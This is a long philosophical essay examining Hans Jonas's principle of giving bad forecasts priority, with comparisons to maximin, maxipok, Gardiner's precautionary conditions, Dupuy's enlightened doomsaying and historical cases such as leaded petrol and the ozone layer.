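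Ferguson points out that fear can also lead to despair or denial, and asks whether Jonas really wanted children to frighten themselves about the end of the world. Jonas wanted fear to produce a "courage of responsibility" instead of paralysis, but gave little advice on how to turn fear into such courage. Research on climate communication does not settle whether frightening or encouraging messages work better. Coronel Tarancón cites studies on the paralysing effect of apocalyptic messages, but also a 2016 study that found no evidence that communicating good news about carbon emissions was effective.

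In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein accepts a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. People applying it would still have to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. Deaths are easy to recognise, but something like Jonas's method could help people recognise other losses, such as the loss of freedom or an end to the arrival of new people.

### Disgust at the new

People may also recoil from something only because it is unfamiliar. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that repugnance at human cloning can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. *Moral Heuristics and Risk* (Sunstein, 2010) casts doubt on this by arguing that simple moral intuitions usually work well for the problems they suit but go wrong when people treat them as universal principles. A horror of tampering with bodies may have protected people from infection and cruelty for thousands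 of years and still be no guide to gene therapy.

In the 1970s many people were repelled by the idea of "test-tube babies". Few still are, now that millions of healthy children have been born through in vitro fertilisation. The early revulsion may have revealed something true, that parents should love their children and not order them like goods, and people may have been wrong only in thinking that the technique threatened this. Jonas could accept that explanation, since he said a principle can hold even if the forecast that suggested it turns out to be wrong. But it means that revulsion alone cannot show that a technology is bad.

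*Uncertainty Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recommends that the public discuss such feelings openly. Disgust at clones, for example, may point to a real uncertainty about their moral status. Officials are wrong to dismiss such feelings as ignorance, or to give in to them without debate, as the article says the German government did after Fukushima. This fits Jonas's description of fear as a first word, but it fits less well with his belief that the principles people discover in this way are certain, because sincere people are horrified by different things.

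In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published a useful check called the reversal test. People who think increasing something would be bad should ask whether reducing it would be good. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why the present amount is about right.

Jonas feared that longer lives would leave too little room for newcomers. If everyone died at forty instead of eighty, a population of eight billion would have 200 million births a year instead of 100 million, and half of all people would be under twenty. Hardly anyone would want this, so people who share Jonas's unease must value newcomers less than they value the years between forty and eighty. They could still be right to refuse a life of eight hundred years, but they would need a reason for stopping near eighty. Jonas might have appealed to evolution, whose results he regarded as a heritage to be kept intact, but natural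 selection favoured bodies that left descendants, whether or not longer lives would have been better for the people living them.

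## Giving bad forecasts priority over good ones

Imagining a disaster can teach people what they value, but they still have to decide what to do. Often one expert predicts the disaster, another predicts a benefit, and nobody can tell who is right. Jonas argued that in such cases, when humanity's future is at stake, the forecast of disaster should count for more. He called this rule the "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis" in *The Imperative of Responsibility* and shortened it in a later book to *in dubio pro malo*, "when in doubt, for the bad". The phrase plays on the courtroom maxim *in dubio pro reo*, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, considers *in dubio pro malo* the most concise statement of Jonas's principle.

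Jonas wanted the bad forecast to take precedence even over hopes that were just as well founded, though he did not think disaster was always the likelier outcome. He limited the rule to undertakings large enough to ruin everything. He thought people do well to ignore remote hopes and fears in private life, because anyone who kept brooding on them would never get round to doing good.

Jonas had in mind a particular way of evading long-range forecasts. Because they are uncertain, someone who dislikes one can always answer that the opposite is just as possible. People can then pick whichever forecast suits their interests, or dismiss them all and wait to see what happens, though mostly later generations will see it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) quotes the American political consultant Frank Luntz, who advised opponents of climate policy to "make the lack of scientific certainty a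 primary issue". If the bad forecast takes priority whenever there is doubt, nobody gains by spreading doubt about it. But people can then gain by producing alarming forecasts, so the rule's effect depends heavily on which forecasts count.

### Why the bad forecast should count for more

Jonas compared modern technology with evolution. Mutations are usually small and mostly unhelpful, but natural selection removes the failures and keeps the rare successes. Life can survive countless such mistakes because no single one puts all of it at risk. Technology combines many small steps into one enormous one, which leaves no time to remove the failures. He also compared a new venture to shooting at a target, which a person can hit in only one way but miss in countless ways. People can tolerate many misses in small matters, a few in large ones, and almost none where the foundations of human existence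 are at stake.

The target comparison does not show that misses are likely, since a good archer seldom misses despite the countless ways to do so. Evolution is also an odd model of safety. It has kept life going, but more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, and humanity is a single species. A simpler version of the argument survives these objections. If a new drug proves harmful in a trial with three hundred volunteers, only they suffer, and the doctors learn something. But when factories have released a new gas into the atmosphere for decades before it proves harmful, everybody has already breathed it.

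Jonas's next premise was that technical developments gain a momentum of their own. People choose the first step freely, but it narrows their choice of the second, and as the pace increases they have less time and freedom to correct mistakes. He concluded that people should be most careful at the beginning. Leaded petrol is an example. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. By then car makers and refineries had begun to rely on it, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021.

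Some developments do stop, though. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 until 2003, then stopped, mainly because it cost too much. Few people had come to depend on the aeroplane, whereas millions of engines needed the petrol. Momentum is therefore common but not inevitable, and people can sometimes judge in advance how strong it will be.

Being careful at the beginning is difficult because people know least then. Jonas gave three reasons why long-range forecasts fail: society and the living world are too complex to calculate, people are unpredictable, and nobody can predict future discoveries. An engineer in the 1930s could be sure that a refrigerator would keep food cold without knowing that its coolant would damage the ozone layer. In 1980, a year after Jonas's book appeared, the British writer David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma. People can easily change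 a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, changing it has become slow and expensive.

However, people who cannot foresee the harm a technology will do cannot foresee all its benefits either. Jonas needed a claim about value to show that the harm should count for more. He made it in his last premise, which concerns what people already have.

Jonas regarded the human ability to tell true from false and good from bad, and to act on those judgements, as an inheritance from evolution that people could lose. He posed a dilemma for anyone who wants to remake human nature. If evolution produced poor results, the people planning the improvement are among those results, and nobody should trust their judgement. If their judgement is good enough for the task, evolution produced something good, and they should respect it.

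The dilemma leaves out the middle ground. A person may reason well enough to notice that people reason badly about large numbers, just as a short-sighted man sees well enough to know that he needs glasses. Jonas could accept such cases, because getting glasses doesn't endanger anyone's ability to see. His real objection was to endangering the whole inheritance to improve it. He thought this loss would be infinite and any gain limited, so no prospect of gain could justify the risk. When critics called him a pessimist, he answered that the greater pessimists were people who thought the present world bad enough to gamble away.

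Jonas's rule depends mainly on the claim about infinite loss, because only that claim could justify refusing a bet with good odds. Speed, momentum and poor foresight are reasons to expect mistakes, but a reckless optimist could accept all three and still think the odds are good.

### What nobody may stake

Jonas saw that every action is partly a bet, since nobody controls all its consequences, and that the stake nearly always includes something belonging to other people. A woman who moves abroad for a better job bets with her children's friendships as well as her own. Banning all such bets would make action impossible, and doing nothing affects others too. Jonas quoted Goethe's remark that whoever acts is always without conscience, and accepted that nobody can avoid some guilt. He ruled out only betting frivolously with what belongs to others, so a man may gamble his own fortune on a whim,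 but not one in which others have a share.

Jonas set a stricter limit on risking everything that other people have, above all their lives. Nobody may do this for his own advantage, or even to save his own life. A statesman may risk his country's destruction in war only to save it from a supreme evil, such as enslavement. He may not take the same risk to win a supreme good, such as a golden age, because, Jonas argued, people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil.

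This exception is narrow. A statesman who risks his nation knows that other peoples will survive if he loses, and Jonas thought such a risk defensible only on that condition. The statesman can also suppose that his own people would consent to the risk, which nobody can suppose of future humanity. Even to save his nation, he may not use means that could destroy mankind.

Jonas therefore held that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action", in the English wording quoted by the Claremont Review of Books. A patient may reasonably choose a drastic treatment that will either cure or kill him, but Jonas thought humanity should put up with imperfect remedies instead.

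Existence and essence can conflict. During the Cold War, some people thought that a nuclear war would be better than a totalitarian world state. If such a state would destroy the essence of man, and only a war that might kill everyone could prevent it, Jonas's prohibition seems to forbid both surrendering and fighting. He settles this elsewhere in the book, where he writes that "the existence of mankind comes first" (quoted by Franzini Tibaldeo), whether or not its record deserves it. This order seems right, because people might overthrow a tyranny after several centuries but cannot recover from extinction. It is less obviously right if the tyranny has the technology to last for ever.

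### Four rules and one decision

Suppose a government must decide whether to develop a powerful new technology. If it does, there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0. If it does not, the future will certainly be worth 50. The numbers stand for everything that matters about each future, including the lives of later generations.

A government that maximises expected value will develop the technology, because a 90 per cent chance of 100 is worth 90, and abstaining gives only 50. It would do so at any risk of extinction below 50 per cent. Many people will find that alarming, and it is a fair illustration of what Jonas feared from calculation.

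Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of developing the technology is extinction, and the worst outcome of abstaining is a future worth 50, so the government abstains. It would abstain even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, because probability plays no part in the rule.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Abstaining gives a 100 per cent chance of that and developing the technology gives 90, so a government following maxipok again abstains. This assumes that a future worth 50 counts as OK. Permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe, so if abstaining meant permanently giving up most of humanity's potential, the government would develop the technology.

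Jonas would abstain, because he holds that nobody may gamble with humanity for the sake of an improvement. Maximin gives the same answer here, but for a different reason. It applies to any decision, even choosing an umbrella, whereas Jonas prohibits only gambles with humanity and would let a government gamble with a tenth of its budget.

Expected value and maxipok favour different choices in this example because one of the good futures is worth twice as much as the other. If abstaining carried a 9 per cent risk of extinction and developing carried 10, a government following maxipok would abstain, giving up half the value of the future to lower the risk by one percentage point. If every future without a catastrophe were worth the same, the two rules would always favour the same choice. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that maxipok depends on a similar assumption, which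 they call Dichotomy, that futures are either very good or catastrophic, with little in between. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the future have an expected value comparable to that of lowering existential risk.

Jonas's prohibition has the same weakness if people read it as a command to minimise the risk of extinction no matter what else is sacrificed. He did not have to face this problem because he thought the choice was between preserving something of infinite value and adding something of finite value to it.

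People who maximise expected value can be cautious too. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. The delay loses so little value because the universe will remain usable for billions of years. If abstaining in the example only postponed the technology for a few decades, the value of abstaining might be 99.9 instead of 50, and maximising expected value would also mean abstaining. A utilitarian who counts future lives and a follower of Jonas may therefore both want to go slowly, but they disagree about whether to go ahead in the end if some risk remains.

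### When nobody knows the odds

The example gives exact odds, which Jonas thought people never have for such decisions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is ambiguity-aversion: when people cannot assign precise probabilities, they should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known.

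Jonas used both arguments without separating them. His doubts about forecasting fall under ambiguity-aversion, and his claim about the inheritance falls under risk-avoidance, though it is more extreme than most.

Ambiguity aversion alone would not lead to Jonas's conclusion in the example. Suppose experts agree only that the risk of extinction lies somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent. A pessimist who assumes 30 per cent still values developing the technology at 70 and abstaining at 50. This rule, which compares the lowest expected value of each option, is called gamma-maximin, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) lists it with maximin among the conservative rules of choice. The pessimist would abstain only if the risk might exceed 50 per cent. So even if Jonas was right that long-range forecasts are unreliable, he also needed the claim about infinite loss to reach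 his conclusion.

### When abstaining is dangerous too

Now suppose that abstaining carries a 12 per cent risk of extinction, perhaps because the technology would have protected people from plagues or asteroids. This risk lowers the expected value of abstaining from 50 to 44. It makes no difference to a government that maximises expected value, but it does to the other three.

| Rule | Abstaining is safe | Abstaining carries a 12% risk of extinction |
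|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Develop (90 against 50) | Develop (90 against 44) |
| Maximin | Abstain (worst outcome 50 against 0) | Tie (worst outcome 0 either way) |
| Maxipok | Abstain (100% safe against 90%) | Develop (90% safe against 88%) |
| Jonas's rule | Abstain | No clear answer |

Jonas's exception allows a risk taken to avert the supreme evil, as the government's would be, but he made it for a nation in a world where other nations would survive. He forbade staking humanity for any purpose. Taken literally, this prohibition rules out developing the technology. It also seems to rule out abstaining, since Jonas said that doing nothing is a form of action and brings its own guilt.

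Jonas's rule of giving bad forecasts priority over good ones doesn't help a government choose between two options that might both lead to extinction. He recommended treating some doubtful dangers as if they were certain, so a government that followed him would have to regard extinction as certain whichever option it chose.

The most natural extension of Jonas's view is that people should choose the smaller risk when they cannot avoid putting humanity at risk. This fits his reason for the exception, that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. It also turns his rule into maxipok for such cases, so the government would develop the technology. Jonas did not take this step. He thought technology serves to improve on what people have achieved, not to rescue them from something intolerable, so he never considered a case in which humanity might need a dangerous invention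 to survive.

A difference of two percentage points is also much smaller than the likely error in any such forecast. Someone who shares Jonas's worries about momentum might therefore look for a third option, such as waiting. If the 12 per cent risk is spread evenly over a century, the risk in the first ten years is about 1.3 per cent. If ten years of research halved the danger of the technology, from 10 per cent to 5, and the technology removed the other dangers once it worked, the total risk of waiting and then developing it would be about 6 per cent, lower than that of either original option. If the research only reduced the danger to 9 per cent, waiting would be slightly riskier than developing the technology immediately.

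Waiting also keeps both choices open. A government that abstains this year can develop the technology next year, but it may be unable to go back after developing it. Jonas's premises about speed and correction help explain this difference, which all four rules leave out.

### Disasters on both sides

Real decisions often resemble the second case. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might disturb the monsoon rains that feed billions of people, and if a war or an economic collapse suddenly stopped it, the suppressed warming would return within years. Without the spraying, the planet might warm enough to melt the great ice sheets. Either choice could lead to disaster, and Jonas's rule can't decide between them because it only ranks forecasts of disaster above forecasts of benefit.

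Jonas's defenders could appeal to momentum, since spraying aerosols to cool the planet would commit later generations to continuing for decades. But the carbon dioxide already in the air also commits them, and for longer. Even with Jonas's rule, people have to compare how bad and how likely each disaster would be, although he certainly did not think it safe to carry on as before.

If merely conceivable disasters count, the difficulty cannot be resolved, because someone can imagine a catastrophe following from any option. Banning a technology, for example, might kill everyone because the banned research would have led by chance to the cure for a future plague.

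Bostrom made a related point about maximin in 2013. People can never reduce the risk of extinction to zero, because some physical process in a distant galaxy might already be on its way to destroy the Earth. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every action. Under maximin, people should choose whatever goes best if extinction is about to happen, which Bostrom concluded would mean that we ought all to start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

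He was right about maximin, but the joke does not work against Jonas's prohibition. Jonas forbade people to stake humanity on a bet, and nobody is betting when the threat is a process in a distant galaxy. The party would break his rule, because people who stopped looking after the future would be putting it at risk. The joke works better against his advice to treat some possible dangers as certain, because someone certain that the world would end next week would have little reason to save for next year.

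### Pascal's wager

Jonas described his advice to give bad forecasts priority as a reversal of Descartes's method. Descartes treated whatever he could doubt as if it were false, in order to find something beyond doubt. Jonas proposed that decision-makers treat a doubtful danger as if it were real, provided it is the right kind of danger.

Jonas saw that giving bad forecasts priority resembled the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. Pascal argued that anyone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because a believer loses only a few pleasures if there is no God and gains eternal happiness if there is. In terms of expected value, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite loss. The usual objection is that the same reasoning also supports not believing, since there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of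 self-interest.

Jonas gave two replies to the comparison with Pascal's wager. First, he argued that even a short life is infinitely valuable compared with nothingness, so a person who sacrifices this life for an eternity that may not exist also risks an infinite loss. His own principle forbids such all-or-nothing bets. Second, he argued that Pascal's gambler calculates his own profit, whereas the duty to preserve humanity has nothing to do with profit.

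As the replies show, Pascal asks people to give up something they have for something that may not exist, while Jonas asks them to protect something that certainly exists. But the trouble with Pascal's wager comes from tiny probabilities, and a threat to humanity can be just as speculative as Pascal's heaven. Jonas does not say in these replies how small a probability must be before people may ignore it.

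Calling the loss infinite also makes things worse. Ten per cent of an infinite loss is infinite, and so is 12 per cent, or a millionth of 1 per cent. Multiplying the loss by its probability therefore can't distinguish a serious danger from a silly one. To prefer the smaller risk, a person has to compare the probabilities directly, as in maxipok, and then even the smallest difference in risk outweighs every other consideration.

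In 2008 two men asked an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, partly because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. If the bare possibility of disaster were enough, Jonas's rule would have forbidden the collider, since knowledge was its only benefit and the imagined harm was the loss of the whole Earth.

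Even a strong answer like the physicists' leaves some doubt. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when someone argues that a risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far higher. It is reasonable to ask for several independent arguments before switching such a machine on, but not for a proof that no mistake is possible, because nobody could supply one.

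*The Imperative of Responsibility* contains a threshold, though readers can easily miss it. When Jonas discusses momentum, he gives priority to possibilities of disaster that are sufficiently well founded, and he distinguishes these from mere products of fear. Bare possibility is enough only for his thought experiments, so he does not want governments to act on every disaster people fear. But he never explains what makes a possibility sufficiently well founded, and his talk of treating doubtful dangers as certain makes the condition easy to forget.

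### What caution costs

Jonas described technical progress as more a matter of indulgence than need, so that people who gave up a risky part of it would lose only something superfluous. But parents needed the medical advances that kept their children alive. In December 1979, a few months after his book came out, an international commission certified the eradication of smallpox, which had killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since 1990, the share of the world's children who die before the age of five has fallen from about 9 per cent to under 4, partly because of vaccines and better medicines.

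Jonas's rule would not have forbidden smallpox vaccination, because vaccination never put humanity as a whole at risk. The objection applies only to technologies that offer large benefits but also carry a real risk to everyone. In such cases Jonas could reply that a dying man may try a dangerous treatment on himself but may not demand one that endangers everybody else. That is a good answer to the man's complaint that he has a right to the treatment, but his death would still be a loss, and by Jonas's own account the people who refused him would bear some guilt for it.

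Postponing a technology sacrifices much less of its benefit than rejecting it permanently. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. At a conference in California the following February, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. By 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by bacteria. The biologists gave the bad prognosis priority while they knew almost nothing about the danger, and stopped as they learned more.

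### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner has offered the most promising way to rescue a rule like Jonas's. He started from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice but thought it suitable only in special circumstances. Gardiner made those circumstances the conditions of what he called a core precautionary principle, and in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he devoted a whole article to it. People may reasonably decide by the worst case when:

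- they have no reliable information about the probabilities;
- they care little about what they might gain above the minimum they can be sure of;
- the other options include outcomes they could not accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The last condition excludes scenarios involving black holes or vengeful gods. According to Hopster, other philosophers have proposed similar conditions under other names. Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement", while Carter and Peterson borrow the legal term *de minimis*, which describes matters too trivial for a court.

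Calling an outcome realistic is consistent with admitting that nobody knows its probability, because people often know a good deal without being able to give a number. Gardiner imagines a father who wonders whether his fifteen-year-old daughter would be happy if the family moved. He knows her character and that she makes friends easily, but not whether the right friend will turn up. He is still much better placed than someone thinking of moving to a country he knows nothing about.

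Gardiner thinks there is a reasonable case that climate change meets the conditions. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of an abrupt change. Economists had estimated that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. Gardiner quotes Thomas Schelling's illustration of how small that loss is: Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060. People who care much less about a two-year delay than about a catastrophe can reasonably base their decision on the worst case.

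The first version of the example, which includes a safe alternative, does not meet Gardiner's conditions, because the probabilities are known and a future worth 100 is far better than one worth 50. His principle therefore does not support abstaining. Jonas would still abstain, so his prohibition is stricter than Gardiner's conditions can justify.

Jonas's text fits some of the conditions well. He argued at length that long-range forecasts are unreliable, and extinction or the loss of genuine human life is plainly unacceptable. The text partly meets the condition that outcomes be realistic, since he asked that the dangers be well founded but didn't say how people should recognise such dangers.

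Jonas's argument is weakest on gains. People need to have enough already before they can care little about gaining more, and Jonas wrote as though everyone did. Most people in 1979 did not, and hundreds of millions were hungry, though the assumption may hold for a professor like Jonas or for rich countries deciding whether to adopt supersonic flight. Gardiner examines what people would give up by being cautious in a particular case, while Jonas made only a general claim about technology.

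The minimum must also be certain. Jonas did not think the existing way of life guaranteed such a minimum, because he expected it to end in ruin. The safe option would have to be a more modest society that did not yet exist, and he could not be certain that anyone could build it without a disaster along the way.

Gardiner's conditions make Jonas's rule easier to defend, but it then applies less often. It covers a new technology whose dangers are realistic but impossible to measure, and whose benefits most people could do without. It doesn't cover a technology that might save as many people as it endangers, or one whose risks experts can estimate fairly well, so people have to weigh the risks and benefits in those cases.

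*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures what people mean by being careful. Its example is navigation, where people follow several precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. This approach suits Jonas's premises better than his own rule does. Someone who worries that a development will become unstoppable should insist on a way to reverse it, and someone who distrusts the forecasts should start on a small scale. Neither needs to believe that the loss would be infinite, and both could allow many experiments that Jonas would have banned.

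## Warnings that are meant to prove false

A government that acts on a forecast of disaster may never find out whether the forecast was right. If engineers warn that a dam will burst and the town repairs it, the dam holds, and anyone who resents the cost can say it would have held anyway. Sociologists call such a warning a self-defeating prophecy, because people who believe it act to keep it from coming true.

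Jonas expected alarmists to be mocked if things turned out less badly than they had warned. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he wrote that this would be deeply unjust, because they prophesy doom in order to avert it. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he added. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes this passage with approval in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. The Claremont Review of Books describes the purpose of such predictions as practical, not theoretical. Someone who predicts a famine should hope to be wrong, unlike an astronomer who predicts an eclipse.

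In the Bible, God sends Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They fast and repent, and God spares them. Jonah had first tried to run away because, in Dupuy's reading, he foresaw that the city would survive and did not want to become a false prophet. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a study of Dupuy's theory of time, summarises this reading.

Some arithmetic supports Jonas. Suppose that half of all alarms are sound, and that disaster follows a sound alarm nine times in ten if people ignore it and one time in ten if they act. No disaster follows a mistaken alarm either way. If no disaster occurs, the chance that the alarm was sound falls only from 50 to 47 per cent if people acted, but to 9 per cent if they ignored it. The absence of disaster after people heed a warning is therefore hardly any evidence against the person who gave it. It is not evidence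 in that person's favour either, and Jonas wrote only that being wrong "may" have been a merit.

### Noah in mourning

Anders had already told a story about a prophet who wants to be wrong. According to Dries and Walker's *Endzeitstimmungsbild* (2023), it opens his book *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972), which the publisher reissued in 1981 as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat").

Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may do. He goes into the city, where a curious crowd asks him who has died. He tells them that many people have died, and that they are the dead. Amused, they ask when this happened. "Tomorrow," he answers. He explains that by the day after tomorrow the flood will already have happened and nobody will be left to remember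 or mourn the dead, so he has come to mourn them today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". A roofer joins them later, because it is raining over the mountains.

Noah's earlier warnings had failed because people can put off fearing something in the future. Mourning normally follows a death, so he wears mourning clothes to show the crowd that the loss has already happened. He speaks as if the flood were over and tells his listeners about their own deaths. The story also addresses a problem specific to extinction. Because no one would survive to mourn the victims, anyone who wants to mourn them has to do it beforehand.

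But an ark does not stop a flood, so the carpenter and the roofer can only hope to prove wrong the prediction that everybody will drown. Anders thought there was no ark for nuclear war, so the story works better as a lesson in how to warn people than in how to save them. Noah also wins his audience by a trick, since nobody in his family has died. Jonas later faced the question of whether leaders may deceive the public for its own good.

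Anders similarly said that he had published his words to keep them from coming true. Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, interprets Anders's career through this remark and treats him as an activist first and a philosopher second. His warnings had mixed results. Polls in the late 1950s showed that most West Germans rejected nuclear arms, but public fear later faded and the arsenals remained.

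### Knowing without believing

Dupuy built his theory of enlightened doomsaying (*catastrophisme éclairé*) on Noah's performance and Jonas's defence of the alarmist. His main book on it came out in French in 2002 and in English in 2023, according to Childs's favourable review, *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*.

The theory starts from the claim that people often fail to believe what they know. Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who remembered that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When the war came, he was amazed at how easily it became part of ordinary life. Dupuy thinks people typically cannot believe in a catastrophe beforehand and find it normal afterwards. If they prevent it, they go on thinking that it could never have happened, and their efforts look wasted.

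This is close to Anders's apocalypse-blindness. Anders blamed that blindness on faith in progress and the way people work, while Dupuy blames a mistaken idea of time. He argues that people regard the future as unreal, so nothing in it can frighten them.

That seems doubtful as an account of how people think. Students dread next week's exam, and workers save for a retirement forty years away, without any special theory of time. People have more trouble with events that are huge and unlike anything they remember, which suggests that they lack experience of such events rather than a better theory of time.

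### Two pictures of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time". It is a tree in which the past is a single trunk and the future divides into branches. A warning describes one branch and is meant to make people take another. When a radio announcer reports a traffic jam, drivers choose a different road, and nobody accuses the announcer of lying if the jam then clears. Dupuy objects that as long as there is a safe branch, people assume they are on it.

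He proposes a second picture, "projected time", which is shaped like a loop. People treat the future as fixed, look back at the present from that future, and respond to what they see. Their response helps to produce that future. His best example is French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners tried to agree on an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on. Firms that expected growth invested, and their investment produced growth.

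The loop closes easily when people want the future they foresee, but Dupuy faces a paradox when they want to prevent it. In projected time, only events that happen at some point are possible. If people prevent a catastrophe completely, it was never possible, and there was never anything to warn them about. Dupuy compares this to a judge who executes people for murders they are going to commit. The executions prevent the murders, so the judge has killed innocent people.

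Dupuy's solution is to leave prevention a small chance of failing. People should form an image of the future terrible and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". He calls the probability of the accident ε (epsilon), the usual symbol for a very small number. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would have no place in the future and people would not fear it. Because ε is above zero, the catastrophe remains part of the future and can frighten people into preventing it, which they do with a probability of 1 − ε. Dupuy insists that the one fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, and that these are not two possible futures with ordinary odds. He compares this to quantum mechanics, where a system can be in a combination of two states.

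According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy asks only that a metaphysics be consistent and useful, much as a physicist may choose one geometry over another for convenience. He does not claim that time really is a loop. Since usefulness is part of his test, it is fair to ask what projected time lets people do that a tree does not.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose officials announce the chance of a disastrous flood in a river town over the next ten years, and the residents build up their flood walls according to what they hear.

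| Chance the officials announce | Actual chance after the residents respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% |

Only the forecast of 20 per cent is accurate once people have heard it. Dupuy calls such a result a fixed point, and he is right that a forecaster whose audience is listening has to look for one. But the idea also works in branching time. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954, without any new metaphysics, that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it.

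The example also shows two problems for the doomsayer. First, the accurate forecast leaves the town with a 20 per cent risk, while the false announcement of certain disaster leaves it with 1 per cent, so someone who cares more about the town than about accuracy has a reason to exaggerate. Second, Dupuy needs ε to be tiny. A forecast of one in a thousand can be a fixed point only if people who hear it take enough precautions to bring the risk down that far, and people who respond that way do not suffer from the disbelief he set out to cure.

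Some evidence supports a more modest version of Dupuy's idea. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain imagined events. People who treated an event as certain gave more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. Whether they placed the event in the past or the future mattered much less. Some companies now use a similar exercise, the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The exercise helps people notice dangers, but Dupuy hoped for more, because he wanted to make them act.

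### Is fate discouraging?

The obvious objection is that people who think a disaster is inevitable will stop trying to prevent it. Inference's *MAD Made World*, an adaptation of Dupuy's own writing on nuclear deterrence, admits that "no one is much motivated to avoid the inevitable". Dupuy answers in *The War That Must Not Occur* that people can postpone even an inevitable catastrophe, perhaps for ever.

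This reply is better than it may sound, since everyone expects to die and most people still look both ways before they cross the road. But they look because the date of their death is open, and by looking they choose between possible futures. Dupuy still holds that the catastrophe is fated, but he has given up the claim that its date is. If people really can postpone it forever, it is hard to see in what sense it was bound to happen.

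*Diabolical Diagramming* raises a more practical difficulty with Dupuy's wish for people to coordinate around one shared image of the future. Those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in, and their power may discourage everybody else. The article therefore argues for a branching future, which people can still fight over. Noah's carpenter also seems to assume one, since he offers his help in the belief that the prophecy can become false.

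### The ozone layer

When a predicted disaster fails to arrive, the people who predicted it may have helped prevent it, or may have been mistaken. A mistaken warning can still have been reasonable. Dupuy describes an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black, so someone who bets on black has made the right bet even if a white ball comes out.

In 1976 an American soldier died of a new influenza, which experts thought might resemble the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, and no epidemic came. The vaccine was not the reason, because countries that had vaccinated no one had no epidemic either. The alarm was mistaken, though not foolish, and it did some harm, because the vaccine gave a small number of people a paralysing nerve disease.

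Such a comparison is one way to tell a mistaken warning from a successful one. It also helps if those who gave the warning explained how the harm would come about, and if someone measured what happened after others acted on it. The warning about the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, does well on all three tests.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere because almost nothing lower down breaks them up. Ultraviolet light would then split off their chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other scientists could check each step of this argument. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.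 Two years later, measurements from research aircraft inside the ozone hole showed that ozone dropped sharply just where chlorine monoxide, a product of the predicted reaction, rose.

In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFCs, and they later banned them almost entirely. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and has fallen since. Using satellite data, Susan Strahan and Anne Douglass found in 2018 that winter ozone destruction over Antarctica had declined by about 20 per cent since 2005, in line with the fall in chlorine.

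We can't observe an Earth on which people kept using CFCs, so the comparison has to come from a computer model. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. The simulation relies on the same chemistry as the original warning, but by 2009 that chemistry had passed many tests against measurements.

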